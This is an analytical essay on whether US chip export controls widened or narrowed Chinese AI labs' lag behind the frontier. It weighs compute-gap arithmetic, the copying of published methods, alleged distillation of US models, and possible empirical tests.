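xAI used about a hundred times as much compute for Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its Qwen model, and got two more points. (Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.)

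*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that frontier ability no longer requires massive spending on pre-training. Its main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI pre-trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI also did extensive post-training on GPT-5, and that takes chips too, as do experiments that never lead to a product. The example shows that a company can move compute between stages, but not that a company with a tenth of the compute can keep up.

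There is better evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less compute. Brendan Burke, the Futurum analyst, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories found their more efficient attention methods because they had less compute.

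Epoch AI doubts that such methods favour the side with fewer chips for long. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so US companies can adopt them, and if both sides make the same saving, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Some methods also save more at larger scale, which helps the side with more compute. Evidence that DeepSeek became efficient is therefore not enough to show that chip controls backfired. DeepSeek must also have gained more from the scarcity than it lost, even after US companies copied what they could.

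### Why a tenfold compute gap can look like months

A tenfold gap sounds as if it should put China years behind. It doesn't, because the frontier moves through a factor of ten quickly.

Suppose the compute used for frontier models grows by a factor of g each year, and better methods multiply what each unit of compute achieves by a factor of a. A country that uses the same methods but has only 1/R of the compute then trails by

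L = log R / log(g × a) years.

Grogan gives a growth rate of four to five times a year for training compute. Amodei's 2025 estimate was that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about four a year. With g = 4.5 and a = 4, effective compute grows 18-fold a year, which gives these lags:

| Compute gap (R) | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months |
| 5-fold | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months |
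| 20-fold | 12 months |

The formula uses rough growth rates and assumes that both sides learn of new methods on the same day, but it is still useful to compare its predictions with measured lags. GPT-5 and V3.1 came out two weeks apart with an 18-fold difference in estimated training compute. The formula predicts a 12-month lag from that difference, but V3.1's measured lag was five to nine months. Epoch AI very tentatively estimates that o1 used ten times as much compute as R1, which implies a lag of nearly ten months, but R1 was only six weeks to four months behind on most measures. DeepSeek lagged less than the formula predicts in both cases. Efficiency, copied methods and distillation could all have contributed, and so could errors in the compute estimates.

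A change in the lag may also reveal little about the controls. Under the formula, controls that halved China's compute would add only about three months to the lag, whatever the gap had been before. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag alone range from about two months to eight and a half, so differences between tests could easily hide an effect of that size.

The lag can also change even if nobody's chip supply does. If the frontier's growth slowed from 18-fold to ninefold a year, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of nearly 13 months instead of just under ten.

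In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the capability gap had stayed roughly constant because the overall compute gap had too. It thought the compute gap might soon widen, because US companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and weak domestic chip production held China back.

### Copying published ideas

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. After OpenAI showed with o1 that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Similarly, in biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

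Copying may also be getting faster. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides recent AI history into eras, each starting with an advance by a frontier laboratory. In each new era, open models have taken half as long as before to match the first closed model. If that trend has nothing to do with chips, it could shorten China's lag even as the controls became more effective.

Copying can save a laboratory only some of the time and money it needs to catch up. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need from other people's results.

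### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is the most disputed of the other explanations. Allegations against DeepSeek go back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people they believed were linked to the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists over 3.4 million alleged exchanges for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax, both much broader operations than DeepSeek's.

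The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and a grey market of relay services that hid where requests came from. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

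The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the 12 came out after R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and late September 2025. The agencies may have meant to include later updates of V3 and R1, but even V3.1 is older than Sonnet 4.5. Most of these models therefore can't explain how DeepSeek came so close to the frontier in January 2025, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also among the 12, were available in time.

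The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had already said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). DeepSeek had denied in 2025 that it deliberately trained V3 on answers from OpenAI's models.

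Some researchers also doubted the evidence when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. They pointed to a lack of proof and to Kimi K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

### How much does distillation explain?

Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the effect of distillation. It weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. The evidence is patchy. After DeepSeek trained Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the models reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, their scores would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Savings across a broad range of skills are probably smaller. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat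 the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

If "several times" means three, Epoch's guess works out to four or five months of lag under the formula above. That would be more than the effect of halving China's compute, so a short lag could mean that the chip controls worked but access to American models made up for much of the loss.

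Others think distillation has a smaller effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are useful for starting off a model's reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert (natolambert), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes how laboratories use such outputs. A laboratory collects perhaps a million prompts with good answers and trains its model to imitate them. It then spends a long time generating and filtering more data, and finally applies reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As that last stage has grown, imitation has come to account for a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on Kimi K3, which followed five weeks later, but the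 agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for that model.

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, far fewer than the roughly 15 trillion used to pre-train V3. "Billions of tokens" could therefore have a real effect, but the token count doesn't show how good the models would have been without that data.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a cleverer test. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude should be weak at hacking even if it is strong elsewhere. Kimi K3 shows this pattern. But V4 Pro was also far behind at rewriting programs in another language and at abstract puzzles, which there is no safety reason to block. Models also learn tasks like long attacks on software through extensive reinforcement learning, so we would expect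 a shortage of chips to produce the same weakness.

### What the lag leaves out

Without adding to the lag, chip controls could greatly reduce how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many experiments it can run. Suppose a US and a Chinese company release equally good models on the same day, but the US company has ten times as many chips. The lag is zero, yet the US company can serve ten times as many customers or run ten times as many experiments. DeepSeek's surcharges for busy hours suggest that its capacity to serve customers was limited in 2026. The lag also excludes models that laboratories keep to themselves, where extra chips may matter most.

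The number of experiments could matter more as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI warned in April that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks this may already be happening. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, adding harder software and science tasks and more private tests. In early December, the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked 12th, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 argues that the new tests exposed a gap that the old ones had hidden. If so, at least part of the apparent widening came from the choice of tests rather than from a recent effect of chips or AI-assisted research.

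Chinese laboratories also face several outside pressures at once. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the threats to the laboratories. If the lag does grow to nine months, the figure won't show which threat was responsible.

### Studies and possible tests

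Jin and colleagues come closest to isolating an effect of US policy. They count software forks around policy events and compare the change among Chinese developers with the change among American developers, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as general excitement about AI. The remaining difference can't be attributed to the controls alone, because a popular Chinese model released near one of those dates would also raise the count. Fork counts also don't measure how many months the controls added to the lag.

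Applying the same method to capability would require laboratories that resemble the Chinese ones but can buy any chip they want, and those are hard to find. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet its open-weight model Ergo came out nearly three times as far behind the closed frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Good access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a lab near the frontier, but Amazon differs from Moonshot in too many other ways for the comparison to show what effect the controls have.

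Comparing Chinese companies with each other is a more promising test. The November 2026 rule restricts their use of data centres abroad. If rented chips matter, companies that depended on them should fall further behind over the following year than companies that didn't. An evaluator would need to test both groups' models on the same tasks before and after the rule, and to know which companies had been renting which chips.

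A similar comparison could test the effect of distillation. The three agencies advised US companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If that works, the damage should appear first in subjects that are new to a Chinese laboratory, where Lambert thinks distillation helps most. A chip shortage should instead cause higher prices, usage limits and fewer experiments.

Both tests would be much stronger with a count of each company's chips, divided into those it bought before the rules, bought under licence, smuggled, rented abroad or got from Chinese manufacturers. Researchers could then at least estimate how much compute the controls had taken away before trying to convert that loss into months of lag.
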